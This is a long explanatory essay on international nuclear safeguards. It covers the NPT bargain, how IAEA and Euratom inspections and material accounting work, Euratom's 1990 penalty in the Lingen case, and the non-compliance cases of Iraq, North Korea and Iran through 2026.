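Governments settled for inspection without the international ownership that the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had thought essential. Two bodies dating from 1957 carry out the inspections. The IAEA works in almost every country, but only with each state's agreement. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) covers only EU members, but its treaty gives it authority over companies as well as governments and makes it the legal owner of their most sensitive nuclear fuel.

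### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The IAEA's founding statute lets it check projects it has supported, but it carries out most of its inspections under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

The treaty's members have unequal obligations. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return it has a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members with that technology promise to share it. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

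The Non-Proliferation Treaty set no date for the five recognised nuclear powers to give up their weapons, which avoided the argument over who would disarm first that had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. Inspectors can check the other members' promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, but they cannot check whether the five are negotiating disarmament in good faith.

The right to peaceful technology also covers some of the technology for making bombs. Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard (2004), in *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors*, describe how policy planners in the US State Department privately warned their superiors about this in 1968. The planners said that a member without weapons could stockpile weapon-usable fuel, say it was for peaceful purposes, and come within weeks of a nuclear arsenal. Even perfect inspection of such a country could give the world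 very little notice.

### The Board, the budget and the inspectors

A 35-nation Board of Governors makes the IAEA's main decisions. The Express Tribune (2026) describes the Board's June session as a quarterly meeting. The outgoing Board chooses 13 members of the next one, mainly for their advanced nuclear industries, and the annual conference of all IAEA members elects the other 22. No Board member has a veto. The budget requires a two-thirds majority, and most other decisions require a simple majority. The Board can find that a state has broken its agreement with the IAEA and report it to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

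The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, and well over a third of it pays for safeguards. The agency employs about 2,500 people. Roughly 300 of them are inspectors, about the same number as the 1946 estimate for a single enrichment plant. In 2024, inspectors and technicians carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities.

### What states have agreed to

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the NPT requires of every member without nuclear weapons, a state declares all its nuclear material and lets the IAEA verify the declaration. On routine inspections, inspectors visit agreed points in declared plants, and the state can reject an inspector the IAEA proposes. The IAEA also had the right to look for undeclared material, but Iraq's secret programme showed in 1991 that it had few practical means of finding it.

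Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement. A state that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, every building at a nuclear site and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice. The IAEA calls these visits complementary access.

In September 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol (Grossi, 2025, *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*). Brazil, which enriches uranium, has long refused the protocol. Even where the protocol applies, inspectors sparingly use the extra access it gives them, known as complementary access. In the year to June 2022, they carried out 2,262 inspections, 676 checks of plant designs and only 140 complementary accesses, according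 to the website Hiroshima for Peace.

Some countries with very little nuclear material have a "small quantities protocol", which exempts them from most inspections. The original version gave the IAEA so little right to inspect that, according to the IAEA (2025), the agency no longer draws any conclusion about the states that still use it. Grossi counted 13 such states. They are unlikely places to build a bomb, but a country with no inspections would be a convenient place to hide part of someone else's programme.

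### Inside an inspection

Before nuclear material arrives at a plant, the state sends the IAEA a description of the building, the equipment and the expected flow of material. Inspectors compare the description with what they find on site and return periodically to look for changes, such as a pipe that is missing from the drawings.

The operator divides the plant into "material balance areas", measures everything that enters or leaves each one, and regularly counts what is there. The count must record the material's type, quantity, location and form, and any changes since the last report (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). The national authority sends the results to the IAEA.

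Inspectors then check whether the books balance. Suppose an area began the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 50 kg and shipped 40 kg. It should now contain 110 kg. If the operator finds 109 kg, 1 kg is "material unaccounted for". The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the general formula:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

At most power reactors this figure should be zero, because the fuel consists of whole assemblies that inspectors can count. A plant that handles powders or liquids will almost never get exactly zero, because scales and chemical tests are imprecise and some material sticks to the equipment. In 1994, about 70 kg of plutonium at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, turned out to have collected inside the machinery.

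Since the operator could falsify the books, inspectors also measure some of the material themselves. How many items they test depends on the chance of detection they want. If a store held 100 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium, a thief who wanted 8 kg would have to replace four cans with dummies. Inspectors would have to test 44 cans at random for a 90% chance of picking at least one dummy, but only six for a 20% chance. These probabilities are the "high" and "low" detection levels in the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary, and the difference in work explains why the IAEA would like to inspect trustworthy countries less.

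Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring the same material again. If the seal on a measured can is intact a year later, the contents should not have changed. Cameras record what happens in rooms where nobody should be moving fuel. Both devices can show signs of tampering. The 2001 glossary counts a broken seal, or a refusal to let inspectors in, as an anomaly that the IAEA must resolve.

Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that can analyse particles weighing far less than a billionth of a gram. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, and particles of highly enriched uranium are hard to explain in a plant that supposedly makes only reactor fuel. The method can also reveal past nuclear work. Grossi reported that samples taken in Syria in 2024 showed many particles of industrially processed uranium at one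 of three locations. But particles don't show how many kilograms a plant handled, so inspectors have to follow up with documents and interviews.

### How much, and how quickly?

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts if everything else were ready, and bases its time limits for detection on these estimates. The table combines the 2022 glossary with the standard time limits in the 2001 edition.

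| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | Time limit for detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium separated from used fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235), unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium still in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
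| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, so critics consider the 8 kg limit too generous. The IAEA's figure allows for material lost during manufacture. A more serious difficulty is that the time limit for detecting missing separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium is longer than the time needed to convert the material into bomb parts. A state could therefore finish the parts before the IAEA was due to detect the loss, although it would still have to assemble the weapon.

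Inspectors also need access to meet the time limits. By September 2025, according to Grossi, the check on Iran's highly enriched uranium was overdue because inspectors had not seen the material for almost three months.

### The missing 80 kilograms

Accounting works worst at large reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel and extract the plutonium. The Rokkasho plant in Japan is designed to handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA's standard for this type of plant allows a measurement uncertainty of 1%, so the standard error of the annual account would be about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In about one year in three, an honest operator's account would be off by more than 80 kg by chance alone.

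The IAEA therefore cannot raise an alarm whenever the books show 8 kg missing. It usually sets the false alarm rate at 5% or less. With errors that follow a normal distribution, a 5% rate means an alarm only when the account is more than 1.645 standard errors short, or about 132 kg. The chance of an alarm then depends on how much somebody has really taken:

| Plutonium taken in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
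| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 234 kg | 29 | 90% |

Taking 8 kg of plutonium, enough for one bomb, barely changes the odds of an alarm. Better instruments would help, but to detect that loss with 90% probability, the operator would have to reduce measurement uncertainty from 1% to about 0.03%.

Another option is to balance the books more often. The plant handles about 667 kg a month, so a 1% uncertainty is only 6.7 kg, and the sudden removal of 8 kg would set off an alarm about a third of the time. However, with twelve monthly tests, a plant with nothing missing would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. A thief could also spread the removal over the year, taking less than 1 kg a month. And if the errors come from one badly calibrated instrument, they all go in the same direction and add up to 80 kg again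 by the end of the year.

Accounting alone therefore cannot rule out a diversion, so at the biggest plants the IAEA also installs its own instruments on tanks and pipes and keeps inspectors on site. These measures are meant to detect the removal of plutonium, which is easier to see than a small shortage in a large total.

Specialists disagree about whether that is enough. The physicist Marvin Miller set out the accounting problem in a 1990 paper that the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* calls "seminal". The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) went further, concluding that the IAEA still could not confidently detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material in time and urging governments to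 stop the spread of enrichment and reprocessing plants.

An accident in Britain gives some support to both sides. In April 2005, operators of the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield discovered that a broken pipe had been leaking, probably since the previous summer. The leaked liquid contained about 160 kg of plutonium, or twenty significant quantities, and for months nobody knew it was in the wrong place. It had collected in a sealed concrete cell, where no one could have carried it off. A discrepancy in the accounts eventually led the operators to look, but far too late to have stopped a thief.

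### From the plant to the whole country

For much of its history the IAEA applied the same checklist to every plant of a given type. It now tries to judge each country as a whole. Its analysts work out how a state could obtain one significant quantity, for example by diverting used fuel and reprocessing it in secret, and plan inspections to cover those routes. According to the glossary, this analysis does not involve judging whether the state intends to do so. Russia and some other governments still worried that treating countries differently would politicize the process, and the IAEA had to confirm that the approach gave it no new rights.

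According to Krawec, analysts compare three kinds of information: what the state reports, what inspectors find, and everything else, including news, scientific papers, trade records and tips from other governments. Software collects publicly available material twice a day, and analysts check the selection by hand.

The best result a country can get is the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The IAEA must have found no sign of undeclared material anywhere in the country, so the country needs an Additional Protocol. The IAEA can then inspect some plants less often. A country with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement normally gets a narrower statement about the material it declared.

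For 2025, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had the protocol, according to *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). This conclusion means only that the IAEA looked properly and found nothing. Ukraine did not receive it because inspectors could not verify some material, for reasons outside Ukraine's control. The IAEA also reached no conclusion about material at several Iranian plants. The system would be worth much less if it gave every friendly government a clean report.

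### Euratom: the owner of the fuel

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded Euratom to develop nuclear power together. France wanted Euratom to own all nuclear material and control the supply, while West Germany preferred to leave both to private companies. According to CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, the dispute lasted until February 1957, when the six heads of government limited common ownership to "special fissile materials", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium.

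Euratom's ownership of special fissile material is weaker than it sounds, because the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives whoever properly holds the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to safeguards and other obligations. A power company therefore treats its fuel much as if it owned it. Unlike the authority proposed in the American plan of 1946, Euratom runs none of its members' power stations or fuel factories. However, the Commission can require a company to deposit surplus special fissile material in a supervised store, and as a last resort it can take nuclear material away.

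The Euratom Supply Agency has more say over what companies buy. It has the first option on nuclear material produced in the member states and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts. In practice, companies negotiate their own deals and send them to the agency to sign. In January 1994 it signed a German utility's contract for natural uranium only on condition that none of the uranium came from the former Soviet republics in the Commonwealth of Independent States. The utility complained, but the European Commission rejected its application in *94/285/Euratom* (1994).

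Governments have not always respected these powers. According to a case summary by InforMEA, a database of environmental law, France stopped telling the Supply Agency about its transactions in 1965. The treaty had called for a review of the supply rules after seven years. The members had not agreed on new rules, and France treated the old ones as expired. The Court of Justice ruled in 1971 that the old rules still applied.

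Euratom's inspectors have stronger rights than the IAEA's. Companies report directly to the Commission. The Commission must consult a state before an inspector's first assignment there, but not before that inspector's later assignments. Inspectors must have access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need. If someone refuses an inspection, the president of the Court of Justice must decide within three days whether to order it. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and get the Court's approval afterwards. National authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get access.

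Article 83 of the treaty lists four penalties for companies, from mild to severe:

- a warning;
- the loss of financial or technical assistance;
- up to four months under an administrator, whom the Commission and the national government choose together;
- the removal of some or all of the company's nuclear material.

If a government is at fault, the Commission can set a deadline for it to act and then take it to the Court without the preliminary steps that EU law usually requires.

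### The containers from Lingen

The Commission used the third of these penalties in 1990 against Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel in Lingen, in north-western Germany. According to the Commission's *90/413/Euratom* (1990), on 8 May a worker took a box of uranium out of two containers on a pallet. Somebody then left the pallet outdoors, next to the empty containers, with three full boxes still inside.

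Three days later another employee loaded the pallet onto a lorry with a consignment of empty containers for the company's American parent. He saw the labels warning of radioactive material, assumed they were out of date, and replaced them with labels marking the containers as empty. An ordinary haulage company drove them to Luxembourg airport, and they were flown from there to Seattle. On 15 May a routine radiation check at the parent's plant in Richland, Washington, revealed about 147 kg of uranium. The company in Lingen, which had not noticed that the uranium was missing, informed the Commission the next day.

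Nobody had stolen anything, and the seals indicated that the boxes were still full. The uranium was low-enriched and contained at most about 5 kg of uranium-235, a fifteenth of a significant quantity. The Commission accepted that the export was an accident but called the infringement serious. The company had not given notice of the export or recorded it, so the Commission could not track the material. The Commission thought a warning too mild and put the company under administration for four months.

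The European Commission's *90/465/Euratom* (1990) named the administrators, with the German government's agreement. They could see every document and give any instruction to managers and staff, but only on matters of safeguards, and they did not run the business.

The company challenged the decision in October. It argued that it had already ordered radiation checks on empty containers and that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead. It had also handled more than 350 consignments since 1979 without a similar mistake. An appeal normally suspends an Article 83 penalty, so the Commission asked the Court to enforce this one at once. The European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) did so on 7 December, two weeks before the four months ended. The company had told the judges that it did not object to the administrators finishing their work, so the order was less dramatic than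 it sounds.

The company made two other arguments in the full case. It argued that the Commission could penalise only an infringement that was still going on, and that the penalty was out of proportion to the mistake. The European Court of Justice dismissed the action in its *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber)* (1993).

The IAEA could not have done this, because it has no authority over a company's managers and could only have asked Germany to explain. But Lingen was an easy test for Euratom, since the company had reported itself and Germany cooperated. A government secretly diverting material through a company it controlled could refuse to agree on an administrator, and inspectors would need its police to get them through the gate. The Commission could still order the company to surrender its material or take the government to court, but like the IAEA, it would ultimately depend on the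 state obeying the law.

Euratom has rarely needed such measures. It gave the operator of Sellafield a formal warning in 2006 over its accounting. Few disputes about safeguards have gone as far as Lingen. *EURATOM, the European Court of Justice, and the Limits of Nuclear Integration* (2011) found that the Court had heard few cases on the substance of Euratom law.

### Two inspectorates in one plant

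| Power | IAEA | Euratom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | Each state accepts its own agreement and may decline the Additional Protocol | The treaty and Commission regulations bind every member and company |
| Inspection | Access as the agreement allows; a state can reject an inspector | Access to all relevant places, data and people, with a court order if needed |
| Punishment | The Board can report a state to the Security Council | The Commission can penalise companies and take states to court |
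| Exit | Three months' notice under the NPT | The EU's withdrawal procedure, which normally takes up to two years |

When the NPT was under negotiation, Euratom's members without nuclear weapons saw no reason to admit a second set of inspectors. The Soviet Union objected that without them, Western European countries would be inspecting themselves. Under a compromise reached in 1973, Euratom keeps its own inspection system and the IAEA independently verifies the results.

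The work now has three layers. The company measures its nuclear material and keeps the records. Euratom checks the company and prepares reports for the IAEA. The IAEA examines those reports, takes its own measurements and assesses how well Euratom's system works. Since 1992 Euratom and the IAEA have shared equipment and combined many of their inspections, but each still reaches its own conclusions.

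The arrangement saves money because the IAEA can do less where a competent regional body has already done a lot. It also meets the Soviet objection reasonably well, since Euratom's findings are never the only evidence. The IAEA also gets help from a body that can order a company to correct its books.

The IAEA and Euratom check for slightly different things, however. The IAEA checks that a country without nuclear weapons has not used its material to make them, whereas Euratom checks that nobody has diverted material from the use its holder declared. A French company that declares some plutonium to be for weapons has not broken Euratom's rule.

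### Why French and British weapons stayed outside

France was the only founder of Euratom that was trying to build a bomb. Jean Monnet, the French official behind much of early European integration, wanted all members to renounce nuclear weapons. That would have put France on the same footing as West Germany, which had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons. Many French legislators found this unacceptable, and in 1956 Prime Minister Guy Mollet assured them that Euratom would not stop France from building a bomb. France tested its first bomb in 1960.

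The treaty therefore exempts material that a member is specially processing for defence, or has placed in a military establishment after such processing. Civilian plants in France remain under Euratom's safeguards. Britain, which had tested a bomb in 1952, could use the same exemption when it joined in 1973. Inspecting warheads or the plants that make them could also have revealed their design to inspectors from other countries, some of which had promised never to learn it.

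The exemption has proved wide. When Britain planned to dismantle a small military reactor in London, the Commission complained that Britain had not sent it the information about radioactive waste that the treaty requires for civilian sites. The Court ruled against the Commission, holding that the Euratom treaty does not cover military installations at all. InforMEA calls the judgment a rare legal defeat for the Commission and says it opened a gap in the EU's safeguards on waste.

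The NPT does not require France or Britain to accept IAEA inspections either, but both volunteered for some, as did the other three recognised nuclear powers. Countries such as West Germany had complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and spare their competitors. The IAEA chooses which of the offered facilities to inspect, and the governments can later withdraw material from inspection. In its yearly statement, the IAEA therefore says that material in the selected facilities stayed in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards".

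Britain left Euratom and the EU in January 2020. At the end of that year, a national regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, took over Euratom's inspections of British companies. Under a new agreement with the IAEA, Britain kept the right to withdraw material for defence, and the IAEA still checks only what Britain offers for inspection.

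## When a state breaks the rules: Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Euratom put a German company under administration for losing track of three boxes of uranium. But when the IAEA concludes that a government has broken its safeguards agreement, it can do little except report the matter to other governments. It has reported Iraq, North Korea and Iran. Iraq lost its weapons programme after a war, North Korea built a bomb, and Iran has refused to let inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025.

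### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Inspectors report a suspected breach to the IAEA's director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds the state in non-compliance, the IAEA's statute requires it to call on the state to correct the breach and to report the finding to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Council can order sanctions or authorise force if nine of its fifteen members vote in favour, but any of the five permanent members can block either step with the veto that Baruch tried to remove in 1946.

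The statute sets no deadline for the report. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not report it until September 2026. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, says the Board kept postponing the report to give Iran time to cooperate.

If the state still does not correct the breach, the IAEA has three penalties of its own:

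- It can cut or suspend technical assistance.
- It can demand the return of material and equipment supplied through the agency.
- Its annual conference can suspend a persistent violator's rights as a member, by a two-thirds vote.

The assistance is roughly €100 million a year for about 150 countries, and much of it supports cancer treatment, farming and nuclear safety. A government willing to spend billions on a bomb can easily do without it. The IAEA can also demand a "special inspection" of a place the state has not declared, but it cannot enter if the state refuses.

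### Iraq: the programme next door

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and checked the declared reactor fuel. Elsewhere on the site, and at plants Iraq had not declared, thousands of people were working on a bomb. One of their methods for enriching uranium used huge electromagnets. The United States had abandoned this method after the Second World War, and foreign governments were not looking for it.

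After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to make one bomb from the declared fuel. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and found it all there, because Iraq had not yet moved it. American bombing interrupted the work two months later.

After Iraq lost the war, the Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons programmes and let inspectors go anywhere. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries taking away the enrichment equipment. The Board found Iraq in non-compliance in July, and inspectors then dismantled the programme. Its discovery led governments to agree on the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA began to use more satellite images and intelligence from other countries.

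Inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002. By March 2003 the IAEA had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded that month anyway, and American search teams later confirmed the IAEA's finding.

### North Korea: caught, and then armed

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It told them it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples showed it had separated plutonium several times, so it might have had much more. American satellite images also showed two apparent waste stores that North Korea had not declared.

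In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of the two sites, the first time it had done so against a state's wishes. North Korea refused and in March gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. China, which opposed sanctions, abstained. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

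In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had already made. The Board cut off all technical assistance except medical aid, and three days later North Korea left the IAEA. That October, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years.

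The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. It argued that it had already served 89 days of the 90-day notice period in 1993. It then extracted plutonium from about 8,000 fuel rods that the inspectors had been watching.

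The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003, but the Council did not impose sanctions until after the country tested a bomb in October 2006. North Korea has tested five more since.

### Iran and the 2015 agreement

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The rules Iran then followed did not require it to declare a plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building Natanz in secret was not clearly a violation. But inspectors soon found that Iran had been hiding work with uranium for 18 years.

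The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, with Russia and China voting in favour. The Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium and passed six resolutions by 2010, most of which imposed or tightened sanctions. Iran instead increased its number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a few hundred to about 19,000. American and European sanctions on Iran's oil and banks hurt its economy more than the UN measures did.

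In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the EU. It promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, and use only about 5,000 centrifuges for enrichment. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. Before the agreement, Iran would have needed two or three months to produce enough material for one bomb. The limits extended this "breakout time" to about a year, which would have given other governments time to respond.

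The negotiators also ensured that no single party could veto an inspection. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a commission of the eight parties could settle the matter by five votes, and the process would take at most 24 days. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU held five votes, so together they could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

### Sanctions that no veto could stop

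The agreement lifted the UN sanctions. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them, so Resolution 2231, which the Security Council adopted unanimously, included a procedure that diplomats called "snapback". The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* reproduces the text. Any party to the agreement could complain of "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, and no other member could veto their return. Similarly, under the EU's rule on deficits, a suspension of funds takes effect unless a qualified majority votes against it.

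The United States left the agreement in May 2018, when the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. President Donald Trump's administration argued that the deal gave Iran too much and provided too little inspection (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). The United States then reimposed sanctions, and in 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits. In 2020 the United States tried to use snapback, but most Council members held that a country that had left the agreement could not. In 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and enriched uranium to 60%, close to the 90% usual for weapons.

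France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025, two months before their power to do so expired. On 19 September four Security Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief and nine voted against, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it failed without a veto. Eight days later the sanctions returned, including an arms embargo, asset freezes and travel bans.

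Russia and China say that the sanctions never came back. *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the committee that should oversee them still had no chair in September 2026. That month the two countries vetoed an extension of the expert panel that would investigate violations, although eleven members voted for it (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). Russia had ended a similar panel on North Korea with a veto in 2024. Snapback made the sanctions binding again, but governments still have to search ships and freeze accounts. A permanent member can decline to do so and stop the UN from documenting the results.

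### Attacked after the finding

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Inspectors had detected uranium traces there, and Western officials suspect these came from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003. Iran says its nuclear work has always been peaceful.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of providing a pretext. But Israel had been preparing the attack for months, and a Board finding does not authorise anyone to use force. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

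On 9 September 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Sanctions returned 18 days later. Iran never carried out the agreement and formally ended it on 20 November, when the Board passed another critical resolution. In February 2026 Grossi attended two rounds of indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

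The Board finally reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. This time Russia and China voted against. When the Council met in October, Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China could veto new sanctions.

### What inspectors can see now

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. After the attacks of June 2025, it occasionally let inspectors into some of the undamaged ones, but between June and September 2026 they visited none. In the following quarter they visited only the Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The table draws mainly on the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment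 plant, its report says* (2026).

| | Just before the attacks of June 2025 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | 440.9 kg, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg | Amount and location unknown |
| Three enrichment plants then operating | Regular inspections | Destroyed or badly damaged; satellite images only |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared on 12 June; first visit planned for 13 June | Exact location and contents unknown |
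| Workshops that make centrifuges | No access since February 2021 | No access |
| Bushehr power plant | Regular inspections | Inspections in some quarters |

Iran's 60% enriched uranium contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's "significant quantity" for a bomb. The agency is supposed to detect the loss of such material within one month, but inspectors have not checked it for almost eighteen months. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the material likely survived the 2025 strikes. In early 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it.

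Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, says that the war makes safe access impossible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Western governments reply that inspectors are ready to return and that no technical obstacle remains. Even if they are right, Iran has another reason to refuse, because showing inspectors where the uranium is could reveal to the United States and Israel what to bomb next. Stalin's government had similar reason to fear a survey of its mines in 1946. President Masoud Pezeshkian has offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), although Iran already has a legal duty to allow inspections.

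### Failing to detect and failing to act

Better inspection would have helped in some of the known cases and made little difference in others. Libya and Syria also hid nuclear work from the IAEA.

| Case | Did the IAEA discover it? | How other governments responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq, before 1991 | No | Forced Iraq to disarm after a war over Kuwait |
| North Korea, 1992 | Yes, within months | Negotiated a freeze; no UN sanctions until the 2006 test |
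| Iran, before 2002 | No | Imposed sanctions, then agreed on limits |
| Libya, before 2003 | No | The United States and Britain persuaded it to give up the programme |
| Syria, before 2007 | No | Israel bombed a suspected reactor; the Security Council took no action |
| Iran, since 2019 | Yes, for declared plants | Failed to revive the agreement; Israel and the United States attacked |

The IAEA missed nuclear work at sites that states had not declared. The Additional Protocol was designed to address this problem, but a state can refuse it, as Syria has, or stop applying it, as Iran did. The IAEA has done much better with declared material. No known bomb contains material that a state secretly removed from a plant under inspection, though Iraq was planning to build such a bomb in 1990.

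Governments knew enough about North Korea, and about Iran after 2019, to act, but they disagreed about what to do. More inspectors would not have changed China's view of sanctions on North Korea or kept the United States in the 2015 agreement with Iran.

### Two readings of Iran

Inspection arguably worked in Iran, and the failure was political. The IAEA confirmed that Iran was keeping to the 2015 agreement, then reported each step beyond its limits. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main findings, but Iran was bombed anyway. He thinks the crisis might not have happened if the agreement had survived.

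The other is that an agency unable to enforce its findings does not protect anyone. Wasil stresses that enforcement depends on what individual governments, especially the great powers, want. Accurate reports did not stop Iran from accumulating enough uranium enriched to 60% for about ten bombs, reassure Israel, or protect Iran from attack.

Both readings fit the IAEA on its own. The 2015 agreement is a better test of what inspection can do, because it combined inspection with limits, rewards and an automatic penalty, known as snapback. Iran stayed within the main limits for over three years, including for a year after the United States left. That is a short trial, and critics could answer that Iran only had to wait, since many of the limits would expire within 10 to 15 years. But the agreement collapsed because an American president could leave it without penalty, while snapback applied only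 to Iran.

Force was not a good substitute for legal enforcement. The attacks wrecked the enrichment plants but ended the inspections that had tracked the uranium. Even a stronger agency would have trouble judging intentions, which are much harder for inspectors to establish than how much uranium a state has. Brundage notes that the United States and Israel apparently disagreed over whether Iran had decided to build a weapon.

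### Counting the countries without a bomb

Three of the six cases ended with the programme destroyed or abandoned, but most countries were never on the list. About 180 states without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their nuclear material, and as far as anyone knows, none of them has a bomb. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today: the five that the treaty recognises; India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined; and North Korea, which left.

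This is a good record, but it doesn't prove that the IAEA caused the restraint. Most of the 180 states had neither the means nor a strong reason to build a bomb. States also choose whether to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out because they wanted to keep the option of building one. Membership therefore partly reflects what governments already intended, as Murdoch and Sandler argued about early cuts in CFCs.

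Some countries that could have built a bomb had other reasons to hold back. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons work. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991, as the Cold War and apartheid were ending.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for such differences in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that states that had ratified the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This finding is better evidence than the raw count, but it does not show how much of the gap came from inspectors, because members also made a public promise and gained easier access to nuclear technology.

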